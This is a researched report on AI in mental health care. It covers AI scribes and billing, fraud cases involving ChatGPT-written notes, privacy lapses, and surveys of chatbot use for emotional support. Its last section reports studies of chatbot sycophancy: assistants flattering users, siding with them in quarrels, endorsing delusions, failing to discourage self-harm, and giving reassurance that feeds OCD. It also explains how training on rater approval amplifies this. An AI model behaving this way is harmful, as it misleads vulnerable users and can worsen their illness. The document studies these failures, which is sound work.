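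AI summaries of long records are harder to check. *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, from the association of North American psychology boards (ASPPB), reports that psychologists already use AI to summarise information and find themes across records. Gabriel Cline, a psychologist on ASPPB's board, recommends treating AI like a capable intern. But checking everything in a summary of a 300-page file could take as long as reading the file itself. A psychologist might instead check only the most important entries, such as past overdoses and current medication, but she would miss anything important that the summary left out.

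Psychologists seem warier of AI as the work gets closer to clinical judgement. In a survey by the National Register of Health Service Psychologists, 46% agreed that using AI to write treatment goals is ethical, but only 30% said the same about writing reports and 29% about interpreting data.

### Billing codes

Traditionally, a medical coder reads the clinician's note and chooses the billing codes. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that tools that suggest codes for a coder to review are already widely used, and that newer ones may assign codes on their own. One developer told GAO that its software was more than 95% accurate in a five-hospital health system. There are few independent studies, and some AI scribes do not keep the recordings that an outsider would need to check accuracy.

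A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether errors raise or lower the bill. If a clinic bills 10,000 codes a year and 5% are wrong, 500 claims need correcting. Random errors would partly cancel out, but 500 errors that all raised the bill would be systematic overcharging. The American law firm McGuireWoods warns in *AI-Assisted Billing Could Create FCA Pitfalls* (2026) that automation can repeat one mistake across thousands of claims.

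Some products both write the clinical note and choose the billing code. mdhub, which sells one for mental health clinics, advertises this as a way to eliminate mismatches between the two that lead insurers to refuse claims. But a mismatch can also alert a coder to a mistake. If a model overstates a patient's illness in the note and picks a code to match, the coder will have less reason to check either.

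In American mental health care, a scribe's effect on payment depends on the type of visit. Psychotherapy codes depend mainly on time, and the "60-minute" code starts at 53 minutes. A scribe that records the exact length of a session could therefore stop a therapist from billing a 50-minute session as 60. A psychiatrist can bill more for a medication visit if the illness is worse or the decision more complex, so the wording of the note matters more.

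Evidence that AI raises bills comes from other kinds of medicine. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found that six large health systems moved towards higher-paying visit codes between 2018 and 2024. The company thinks fuller documentation is the likely reason. But scribes based on language models were not yet common in the first several years of that period, and the national coding rules changed in 2021, so the scribes can't explain the whole increase.

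Insurers and hospitals interpret such figures differently. A Blue Cross Blue Shield study linked about $22 million in extra spending on maternity care to a gap between billing codes and the care patients received, according to ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement*. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the accusation that AI inflates bills is unsubstantiated and that hospital patients are older and sicker. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* raises the possibility that clinicians used to bill for less work than they did, in which case higher bills may be more accurate. Depression may be an exception to the rise, since Castro and colleagues found fewer depression codes at check-ups with an AI scribe.

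### One session, written for two readers

American insurers generally pay only for treatment that meets their definition of "medical necessity", which roughly means that the patient has a diagnosable condition, needs this treatment for it, and is likely to benefit. Providers have to show this in treatment plans, requests for prior approval and appeals, and a language model can draft each of these from the patient's record and the insurer's criteria.

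Suppose Denise tells her therapist she slept badly on three nights last week, down from six a month ago. On Tuesday she nearly called in sick, but she drove her route and was proud of it. Her PHQ-9 score has fallen from 16 to 11. The therapist asks about suicide, and Denise says she has not thought about it since her overdose at 19. The therapist would like eight more sessions.

| Subject | Note for a colleague | Accurate note for the insurer | Note from a tool tuned to get claims paid |
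|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Much better, still bad before her son's handovers | Insomnia three nights a week, down from six | Persistent insomnia |
| Work | Nearly stayed home Tuesday, went in, proud of it | Low mood still affects work, nearly missed one shift | Significant occupational impairment |
| Symptoms | PHQ-9 of 11, was 16 | Moderate depression, PHQ-9 of 11, responding to treatment | Ongoing moderate depression, PHQ-9 of 11 |
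| Suicide risk | No thoughts since overdose at 19 | No current thoughts, one overdose at 19 | History of suicide attempt, requires continued monitoring |

The accurate note for the insurer rightly differs from the one for the colleague, because a colleague may want to know that handovers upset Denise, while the insurer needs to know why she still needs treatment. Each phrase in the last column has some basis in the session, but together they describe a woman who is not getting better and may be in danger.

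A vendor could arrive at this wording without meaning to exaggerate. Suppose it tests two styles on 1,000 claims each, and insurers refuse 80 claims in the milder style and 50 in the stronger one. The vendor keeps the stronger style because refusals are easy to count, while checking the notes for accuracy would mean listening to the sessions. The tool may then base each new note on the previous one. If Denise's November note went back to "nearly missed one shift", she would appear to have recovered suddenly, and the insurer might stop paying. A tool chosen because it reduces refusals might therefore keep describing her as severely impaired.

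Therapists wrote with insurers in mind long before AI. But a therapist who chooses a stronger phrase herself knows she has done so, and can tell a colleague how the patient really is. She may not notice such a phrase in a draft written by software, especially if she only checks the draft for false statements. mdhub advertises "defensible language" and templates that fit insurers' requirements, which suggests that clinics want help writing for insurers. It also says that its notes come from real session transcripts, which should make invented symptoms less likely, but a tool can still select the worst parts of a session.

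Denise may read the note on the clinic's website that evening. Her therapist told her she was doing well, but the note describes "significant occupational impairment". She could conclude that the therapist was only being kind, or that the clinic thinks she is unfit to drive. She may then say less about work next time. KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI-generated progress notes in psychotherapy* (2026), an opinion article, similarly complains that notes built around treatment plans and diagnostic codes force complex experiences into templates. There is little evidence yet for either concern. A clinic could investigate by asking therapists to rate each patient's severity privately, then comparing those ratings with the notes it sends to insurers.

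### Audits and faked notes

Clinicians have good reason to want notes that will pass an audit. An insurer demanded $28,000 from a part-time therapist in Massachusetts, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Massachusetts therapist hit with a $28,000 bill from insurance company*. Becker's Behavioral Health's *North Carolina behavioral health provider to pay $1.9M* reports that Mindpath Care Centers agreed to pay $1.9 million over allegations that it billed Medicare for psychotherapy and medication visits from 2018 to 2020 without the required documentation. Neither case is known to involve AI.

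Most known cases involving AI-written notes are about plain fraud. In June 2026, Arizona's Medicaid agency, which pays for the care of people on low incomes, suspended Sacred Circles of Healing and Wellness, a clinic on the Navajo Nation. The agency accused the clinic of making staff generate clinical notes with ChatGPT instead of documenting services themselves, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona behavioral health clinic suspended for allegations of Medicaid fraud* (2026). It made more than 30 allegations in total, including billing for people who never attended. The state had paid the clinic nearly $295,000 in six months and later excluded it for five years, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *AZ Medicaid agency bans clinic over alleged fraud using AI, recruitment bonuses*.

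Two Minnesota fraud cases involved housing support for people with disabilities, including mental illness. Two men who took about $3.5 million used ChatGPT to create fake client notes when insurers asked for proof, according to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud*. Four others did much the same after signing up about 350 people, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*. Both schemes began months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the men used it to hide fraud that was already under way.

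There seems to be no public case of a clinician who treated a patient and then billed from an AI note that overstated the illness. Such a case would be much harder for an auditor to detect, because the session took place and the note would support the billing code.

### Software that checks notes and sessions

Compliance software scans notes for problems such as a missing signature, session time or treatment goal. Vendors sell it partly by appealing to fear of investigations. Brellium, for example, tells readers that a congressional committee wrote to ten states in March demanding records on Medicaid fraud. The software is useful for catching omissions before an auditor does, but a note can be complete and still be false.

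A Virginia case that didn't involve AI illustrates the difference between checking notes for missing entries and checking billing totals. In the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. T'Aisya Squire* (2026), prosecutors allege that Divine Youth Counseling billed for two professionals at crisis sessions when at most one was there. After an insurer's audit, the company gave staff a new template in which both professionals greeted the patient, assessed his mood and reviewed his safety plan. It told them that these and other stock sentences "should be a part of EVERY note". Such notes could easily have passed a scan for missing entries. The billing totals were more revealing, because they meant that the company's two licensed professionals would have had to work an average of 21 hours every business day in 2022.

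Quality-monitoring software scores how therapists conduct their sessions. It might check whether a therapist set an agenda, asked open questions or assessed suicide risk, and a supervisor could use the scores to choose which recordings to hear. The software would cover every session, while most supervisors have time for only a few. The risk is that therapists learn to do what scores well even when it doesn't suit the patient. If a patient arrives in tears after a court hearing, a therapist who first asks her to agree on an agenda may score higher than one who lets her talk. No independent study seems to show that scoring sessions this way helps patients get better.

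### Insurers' automated reviews

Insurers and public agencies also use software to choose which claims to question. In the Virginia case, the claims added up to impossible working days, but one insurer began its audit only after a tip about the billing. Insurers there do not normally see progress notes. Automated checks could find such patterns sooner, which supports the argument for using them. Snell & Wilmer's *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026) describes the first prosecution from a new federal data centre for health care fraud. It concerns $67 million in claims to Illinois Medicaid for behavioural health services that nobody provided.

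Insurers also say they need to respond to billing software. Axios reports that some are reducing payments or cracking down on coding. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that health plans rank AI-assisted billing among their main cost pressures for 2027.

Clinicians reply that an unusual insurance claim may be legitimate. A therapist who specialises in trauma will probably see some patients for longer than average, so software that flags long treatment will flag her more often. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare settled with federal and New York authorities over practices that included using an algorithm to select psychotherapy patients for extra review. Mona Birjandi, an economist at a New York law firm, told Government Technology that fraud-detection tools get impressive results but are "not without unintended consequences".

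Privacy is another objection. ClearHealthCosts (2024) reported that therapists were already protesting an insurer's demand for entire mental health records. Insurers have limited how much they ask for because paying people to read thousands of full records is expensive, but a language model could remove that limit.

There seem to be no public figures on how often automated review leads insurers to refuse mental health claims, or how many of those refusals are mistakes. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether insurers are mostly catching overbilling or mostly discouraging honest therapists. Therapists' and insurers' software may also make each other worse. If insurers' models learn to discount phrases such as "significant impairment", a therapist with a severely ill patient will need stronger words to get the same sessions approved.

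### Patient details in general chat assistants

A clinician can do most of these tasks without special software, for example by pasting her notes into ChatGPT and asking for a letter. In the National Register's survey, 39 of the 294 psychologists who used AI for work (13.3%) said they had entered protected health information, such as names, diagnoses or notes. Another 2.4% were unsure.

The true share of people who entered patient information is probably higher. In the same survey, 93 people used AI to write session notes, but only 46 said that they had entered patient information or were unsure. At least 47 people therefore wrote notes with AI while saying that they had entered none. Some may have typed only general points and added the details later. Others may have thought that removing the name was enough, but "a bus driver in her forties, in a custody dispute, who took an overdose at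 19" could identify Denise to anyone who knows her. People may also be reluctant to admit breaking privacy rules.

American clinicians can generally enter patient information into a tool if the software company signs a business associate agreement, a contract to protect the data. Of the 39 psychologists, 27 said their tool complied with the federal privacy rule, but only 21 said they had such an agreement. At least six therefore considered their tool compliant without reporting the contract that compliance normally requires. Four said they had neither a compliant tool nor an agreement.

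Almost all the AI users (96.6%) said they reviewed or edited the output before using it officially. This checking may catch a wrong dose in a letter, but by then the AI company has the patient's details.

An employer can reduce the privacy risk by providing an approved assistant, but clinicians may then use it for more than the employer planned. The US Department of Veterans Affairs compared its general chat tools to search engines, according to *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), an article on the small news blog Bureaucracy Times. The department's inspector general found staff using the tools to draft clinical notes without the safeguards for high-impact AI. The department's system for reporting patient safety problems had no category for AI, so it would have been hard to tell whether any of those notes had harmed a patient.

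## How many patients take their problems to general chat assistants?

In the most reliable American surveys, 10% to 16% of adults and nearly one in five young people have used a chatbot for emotional support or mental health advice. Much higher figures come from broader questions or from groups where such use is unusually common. It is less clear how many people in treatment take their problems to a general assistant, as Denise does. Most surveys also count companion apps and therapy chatbots, not just general assistants such as ChatGPT.

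### What the surveys asked

In a November 2025 survey by RAND, an American research organisation, 19.2% of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 said they had used AI chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed (*Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*, 2026). A similar survey early in 2025 found 13.1%.

Most of these young people ask for such advice only now and then. Of those who had ever done so, 10.8% did it at least weekly and another 5.8% daily or almost daily, according to KPRC's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). These two groups together make up about 3% of all young people. RAND points out that the 19.2% who had asked a chatbot is close to the 19.8% who had counselling from a professional, but the 19.2% includes people who asked only once.

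KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 16% of adults had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing. The share was 28% among those under 30 and 8% among those aged 50 or over. In a larger survey the same month, Pew Research Center asked about "emotional support or advice" and got a lower figure, 10% (*Americans and AI*, 2026).

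Other surveys have produced higher figures. One appears in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Two more come from American studies, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) and Ueda's *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026), which surveyed adults under 50. The polling companies Ipsos BVA and Gallup surveyed young people in several countries, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* and Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

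| Survey | Date | Respondents | Use it asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Information or advice on mental health or emotional wellbeing, past year | 16% |
| RAND | November 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, ever | 19% |
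| Elon University | May 2026 | US adults | Social, emotional and personal purposes | 27% |
| AISI | 2025 | 2,028 people in the UK | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction, past year | 33% |
| Ueda | October 2025 | 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 | Discussing or dealing with mental health concerns, at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
| Ipsos BVA (Reuters) | Early 2026 | 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland | Discussing intimate or personal matters | Nearly half |
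| Gallup (Gault) | Published November 2026 | Over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Asking for advice | 68% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Denise's answer to a survey would depend on how the question was worded. If she asks ChatGPT whether her tablets cause nightmares, she has sought mental health information and belongs in KFF's 16%, but she might not call it emotional support. If she asks whether she was right to refuse her husband an extra weekend, she has asked for advice on a personal matter, but she might not think of it as mental health. Gallup's 68% seems to cover advice of any kind, so it would include a student who asked which phone to buy.

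The broader surveys often fit the narrower ones when they give more detail. Half of the people in Elon University's 27% agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, which is about 14% of American adults, between Pew's figure and KFF's. In Britain, AISI found that a third of people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

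Ueda's result is harder to reconcile with the others. More than a third of the sample used AI for mental health concerns in a typical week, yet in KFF's survey only 18% of people aged 30 to 49 and 28% of those under 30 had done so in a whole year. Ueda recruited from a commercial panel of people who regularly take online surveys and may use new software more than most, although the invitations did not mention AI and so should not have attracted enthusiasts. Seven in ten participants had ever seen a mental health professional, probably a larger share than in the general population. The survey counted "personal difficulties" as mental health concerns. It also asked on how many days people used AI this way without first asking whether they did, which may have led some to pick a number above zero. Ueda warns against treating the percentages as national estimates.

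Some of the most quoted figures leave out people who don't use AI. Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* reports that 48.7% of respondents used language models for therapeutic support, but all the respondents already used AI and reported mental health problems. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 250 have a mental health problem and 150 of those use AI. If 73 of those 150 use it for support, they are 49% of the AI users with a problem, 29% of everyone with a problem and 7% of the town.

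### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

Company usage data don't depend, as surveys do, on what people remember and are willing to admit. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% express suicidal intent, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two shares to about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. One person can belong to more than one group, so the numbers cannot be added up.

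These figures are compatible with the surveys because they measure something much rarer over a much shorter time. None of Denise's three questions would count as a sign of crisis. OpenAI's figure includes suicidal people only if they say so fairly openly to ChatGPT that week. In Ueda's sample, 18% had thought about killing themselves at least "sometimes" in the past year, but most of them probably didn't tell a chatbot in any given week.

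Small classification errors could also change the estimates a lot. Nobody could read the conversations of 800 million people, so OpenAI presumably used software to classify them. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, that would be about 400,000 people, a third of the 1.2 million. It could also miss people who only hint, for example by writing that their children would manage fine without them. Outside researchers would need a sample of conversations to check for either kind of error.

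OpenAI does not seem to have updated these shares since. They may not hold for today's users, because the mix of people who use ChatGPT has changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and countries, and among users with typically feminine names.

### What people want from a chat assistant

KFF asked what people had used AI for when they sought help with their mental health. Eleven percent of all adults had looked up symptoms or conditions, and the same share had gotten advice or coping skills. Ten percent had compared treatments, and 9% had talked through their concerns as they might with a companion. Seven percent had used AI to help them decide whether to seek professional care, which is partly a triage task.

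Speed is the most common reason people give. In KFF's survey, 65% of those who used AI for physical or mental health said that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. Another major reason was difficulty affording care, cited by 19%. Having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for 18% of users overall and 38% of those under 30. A small share of respondents in a Gallup and West Health study also gave trouble getting care as a reason, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026).

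These answers all cover health in general, and people may have different reasons for asking about a rash than about panic attacks. KFF's figures on insurance are better evidence that cost matters for mental health. Thirty percent of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, but the two groups used it about equally for physical health. Uninsured people tend to be younger, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. Even if every uninsured adult were under 30, age alone would account for a rate of only about 28%.

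Yet richer people use chatbots more for health overall. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 48% of upper-income adults used them for health in June 2026, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Many of the upper-income users were looking up lab results or a doctor's diagnosis, so they were adding to the care they already had.

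Embarrassment is another reason people turn to chatbots. In the same survey, 18% of American adults, about half of those who used chatbots for health, had used them for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Among the young Europeans in the Ipsos BVA survey, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists. More found it easy to talk to friends (68%) and parents (61%).

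People who choose a chatbot for privacy usually want privacy from those around them. In Elon University's survey, 39% of the people who used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes had told it things they would not tell other people. A person can discuss a diagnosis with ChatGPT without a sister or an employer finding out from it, but the company that runs it receives everything the person types. KFF found that 77% of adults worry about the privacy of medical information they give to AI tools, though 41% of those who use AI for health have uploaded some.

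### What patients tell other people

In RAND's November 2025 survey, 63.3% of young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it. About 28% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician, so fewer than one in six could have told a clinician.

Some of them may not have thought it worth mentioning, just as few people tell others they looked something up on Google. Others may expect disapproval. In a June 2026 survey, 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 23% thought the opposite (Pew Research Center, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 2026). Students whose friends hold the more negative view may keep their chatbot use private for that reason.

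In April 2026, the American Psychological Association asked psychologists what they hear from patients about AI. Its news release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, reports that 39% had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves. About a third had patients who used it to help with their treatment (33%) or as an additional mental health professional (35%). Some had patients who used chatbots for friendship (22%) or intimate relationships (13%).

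These percentages are shares of psychologists, so they are a poor guide to how many patients use AI. A psychologist with 40 patients counts the same whether one or 30 of them have asked ChatGPT for a diagnosis. Although 77% of psychologists have patients who use AI, the share of patients who use it could be much smaller.

The figures for harm come from an even smaller group, psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots. Of these psychologists, 36% saw patients becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% saw patients developing distorted thinking or delusions, while 68% had patients who felt supported or validated.

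Only 1,242 psychologists completed the survey, a response rate of 6.3%. That rate fits the number of invitations reported by epocrates, more than 19,700. According to the news release, the Association invited more than 22,000, which would put the rate below 6%. Perhaps the smaller number leaves out emails that never arrived. Either way, psychologists with a striking story about a patient and a chatbot may have been more likely to reply.

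### Patients who are already in treatment

People who use chatbots for their mental health are often also in contact with professionals. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the journal article on RAND's survey, reports that young people who had discussed their mental health with a physician in the past six months were more likely to have used chatbots for advice (adjusted odds ratio 1.89, 95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). In Ueda's sample, about 80% of weekly users had seen a mental health professional at some time, compared with 65% of everyone else. One explanation is that people with more symptoms look for help in more places.

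It is less clear whether chatbots replace some of that care. Of the 511 people in Ueda's survey who used AI and had ever seen a professional, 28% said they had seen one less often since they started using AI. But many of the people Ueda surveyed were no longer in treatment, and some of the 511 may have stopped because they got better or lost their insurance. KFF found that 42% of people who used AI for mental health followed up with a mental health professional, with a margin of error of eight points. The other 58% include people who only wanted to know what a panic attack is and people who needed treatment but did not get it.

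No survey seems to have measured how often clinicians ask patients about chatbot use. The Association's April survey recorded what psychologists had heard, which is not the same as what they would have heard by asking every patient. *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that a 2026 paper in *JAMA Psychiatry* argues therapists should ask routinely, as they do about sleep, exercise and alcohol. An extract in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) suggests that patients probably use chatbots between sessions for emotional support and help with difficult experiences.

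A clinician who doesn't ask about chatbot use can misread how a patient is doing. Suppose Denise, a bus driver, reads in a ChatGPT answer that some people have fewer nightmares if they take their tablets in the morning, and she switches without telling anyone. At her next appointment, she says the nightmares have stopped but she feels drowsy at work. Her psychiatrist, who thinks she still takes the tablets at night, may blame depression for the drowsiness and raise the dose of the drug that is causing it.

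## What happens when a chat assistant agrees too readily?

Chat assistants tend to side with the person typing, partly because developers train them on people's ratings and people like being agreed with. In experiments, this agreement made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make peace. Some newer models endorse delusions far less often than GPT-4o, the OpenAI model involved in many reported cases. It is much harder to show that an assistant's agreement has made anyone's mental illness worse, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already becoming ill.

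### How approval turns into agreement

Developers refine a language model by rewarding answers that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe, and liked by users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of ratings data from Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Raters sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

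A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters compare two replies to Denise's question about stopping her antidepressant, and 60 out of 100 prefer the one that praises her for listening to her body. In the standard mathematical account of this training, the model's final odds of giving that reply are its original odds multiplied by (60/40)^(1/β), where a smaller β lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. If the model started at even odds and β is 0.1, the final odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the model would praise Denise about 98% of the time.

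*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of the evidence on how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects sycophancy is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the training method. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that collecting more ratings can't solve the problem, because a rater's choice between two answers doesn't show whether she chose for quality or agreeableness. That may be true of ratings, but developers also use other signals, and some newer models are clearly less sycophantic.

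OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its early assessment, OpenAI said this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later, and promised to add such tests and to let sycophancy problems block a release. Trials that rely on users' approval are a poor way to detect sycophancy, because users tend to like sycophantic answers.

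### Why long conversations make it worse

In a long conversation, a language model generates each reply from text that includes its own earlier replies. If an assistant accepted in its tenth reply that a man's neighbours were sending him signals, disagreeing with him in the fiftieth would contradict the replies in between. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls this build-up "narrative debt". In its simulated conversations with deluded users, assistants that had accepted the user's premises for longer were less likely to direct the user to help (correlation −0.44). In conversations with users who were distressed but not deluded, the correlation was slightly positive.

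Emotional conversations may add a second pressure to agree. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), models stated their assumptions about a simulated user during 20-turn conversations. They increasingly assumed that the user wanted emotional support and company, and two of the three models became less likely to assume that the user wanted information. If Denise starts by asking about nightmares, goes on to talk about her marriage and then asks about her tablets, the assistant may comfort her when she needs a fact.

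In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that assistants' replies became more concerning as conversations progressed, especially with users who seemed manic or psychotic. They ran 810 conversations between nine assistants and a model that played vulnerable users. The test's design caused part of the rise, because the simulated user was trying to provoke a failure and the conversation ended when it succeeded.

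Careful reasoning may not protect users from being misled by a chatbot that agrees too readily. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who updated their beliefs perfectly rationally but did not know that the chatbot was sycophantic. They started undecided about a claim and talked with the chatbot for 100 rounds. The more sycophantic the chatbot was, the more users became confident of something false. This is a mathematical model, so it shows how such false confidence could develop but not how often it does in real people.

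### Two sides of a quarrel

The clearest evidence that sycophancy changes people's minds comes from research on ordinary conflicts. Cheng and colleagues first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes another test, in which models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. If Denise and her husband each asked about the extra weekend with their son, the same assistant could tell them both they were right.

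Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on people's judgments. In the only one with a live model, 800 American adults chatted with it for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. One version endorsed the participant's actions and the other disapproved of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were 13% more willing to use it again. In a separate experiment, participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

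The experiments compared different replies under controlled conditions, so they can show that the replies caused the difference. They can't show how much of it came from endorsement and how much from disapproval, because no group received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured intentions right after one conversation, among members of the public rather than patients, and did not check whether participants later made peace.

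### Do newer models still endorse delusions?

Psychiatrists try to take a deluded patient's distress seriously without agreeing with the delusion. To test whether assistants can do this, Aquilina and colleagues had a model play 30 invented people, based on 40 reported cases, in 16-turn conversations with six assistants. Each person had two versions, one distressed and deluded, the other only distressed.

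GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. The models usually identified the distress when asked to assess it, but some stopped acting on it once a delusion was involved. In the most dangerous phase of the conversation, OLMo-3-7B directed users towards help in 37% of its replies to those who were only distressed and 8% of its replies to those with a delusion.

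Telling a model to check for delusions and then plan a response reduced its agreement with them, but telling it to assess the user's distress before replying did not. The weaker models were bad at checking for delusions. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages that contained them, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged as delusional 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed.

For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) obtained real chat histories from 18 people who said they had suffered delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They replayed 589 selected passages to newer models and had each model write the next reply at every point. A separate model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, declaring romantic feelings or telling the user that an idea had grand significance. The table gives the share of replies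 with behaviours in three of the behaviour groups.

| Model | Delusional | Romantic or otherwise relational | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86% | 67% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 11% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13% | – | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 27% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | – | 38% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% | 53% | – |

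These rates are much higher than one would expect in everyday use, because Moore and colleagues chose passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. This selection also explains some of the gap between the original replies and GPT-4o's when they retested it. The judging model matched human labels about 78% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

A model that seldom agrees with users can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B seldom endorsed delusions, but it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5% of the replies that called for it, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4. Some failures were also more common in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. Sycophancy as they measured it did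 not clearly rise with conversation length, but delusional and relational behaviour did.

GPT-5.4 did worse in the replay test than the slightly newer GPT-5.5 did in the simulations, perhaps because the real passages already contained many replies that accepted the delusion. A model may handle a fresh conversation well but still go along with a delusion that earlier replies have accepted. GPT-5.4 might not have given those earlier replies itself, so the test could overstate its risk. The test could also understate the risk because it left out memory features, which OpenAI says can worsen sycophancy in some cases. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, so the figures may already be out of date.

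In a *JAMA Psychiatry* study from March 2026, psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the free version was the most likely to affirm disordered thinking. People who can't afford a subscription may therefore be the most exposed to such replies.

### Reassurance tonight, more fear next month

Martin, an invented colleague of Denise's, has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). He felt a bump while driving his last run of the day, and at home he can't stop thinking that he hit a cyclist. He asks ChatGPT whether he would have noticed. It replies that a driver would almost certainly have felt and heard a collision, and that the bump was probably a pothole. His fear drops from 8 out of 10 to 2, and he goes to bed.

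Twenty minutes later, he wonders whether the rain could have hidden the noise. He asks about that too, and the answer is again kind and plausible. Three weeks later, he asks a dozen questions after every shift and dreads routes that never used to worry him.

Each answer may have been accurate, so a fact-check alone would not reveal the problem. The relief Martin gets from each answer makes him more likely to ask again. It also ends his doubt before he can learn that he can tolerate it and that the disaster he fears won't follow. Exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, works by giving patients the experience they need to learn this. For example, Martin might drive the route, go home, and deliberately leave the question unanswered.

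In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) argue that chat assistants could undermine this treatment because they answer immediately, tailor the answer to the exact fear, and can be asked any number of times. Martin's wife, by contrast, would probably lose patience by the fourth question. Symptoms often get worse when relatives keep giving reassurance, and Zaboski and colleagues expect the same when assistants give it. They acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what patients learn in treatment.

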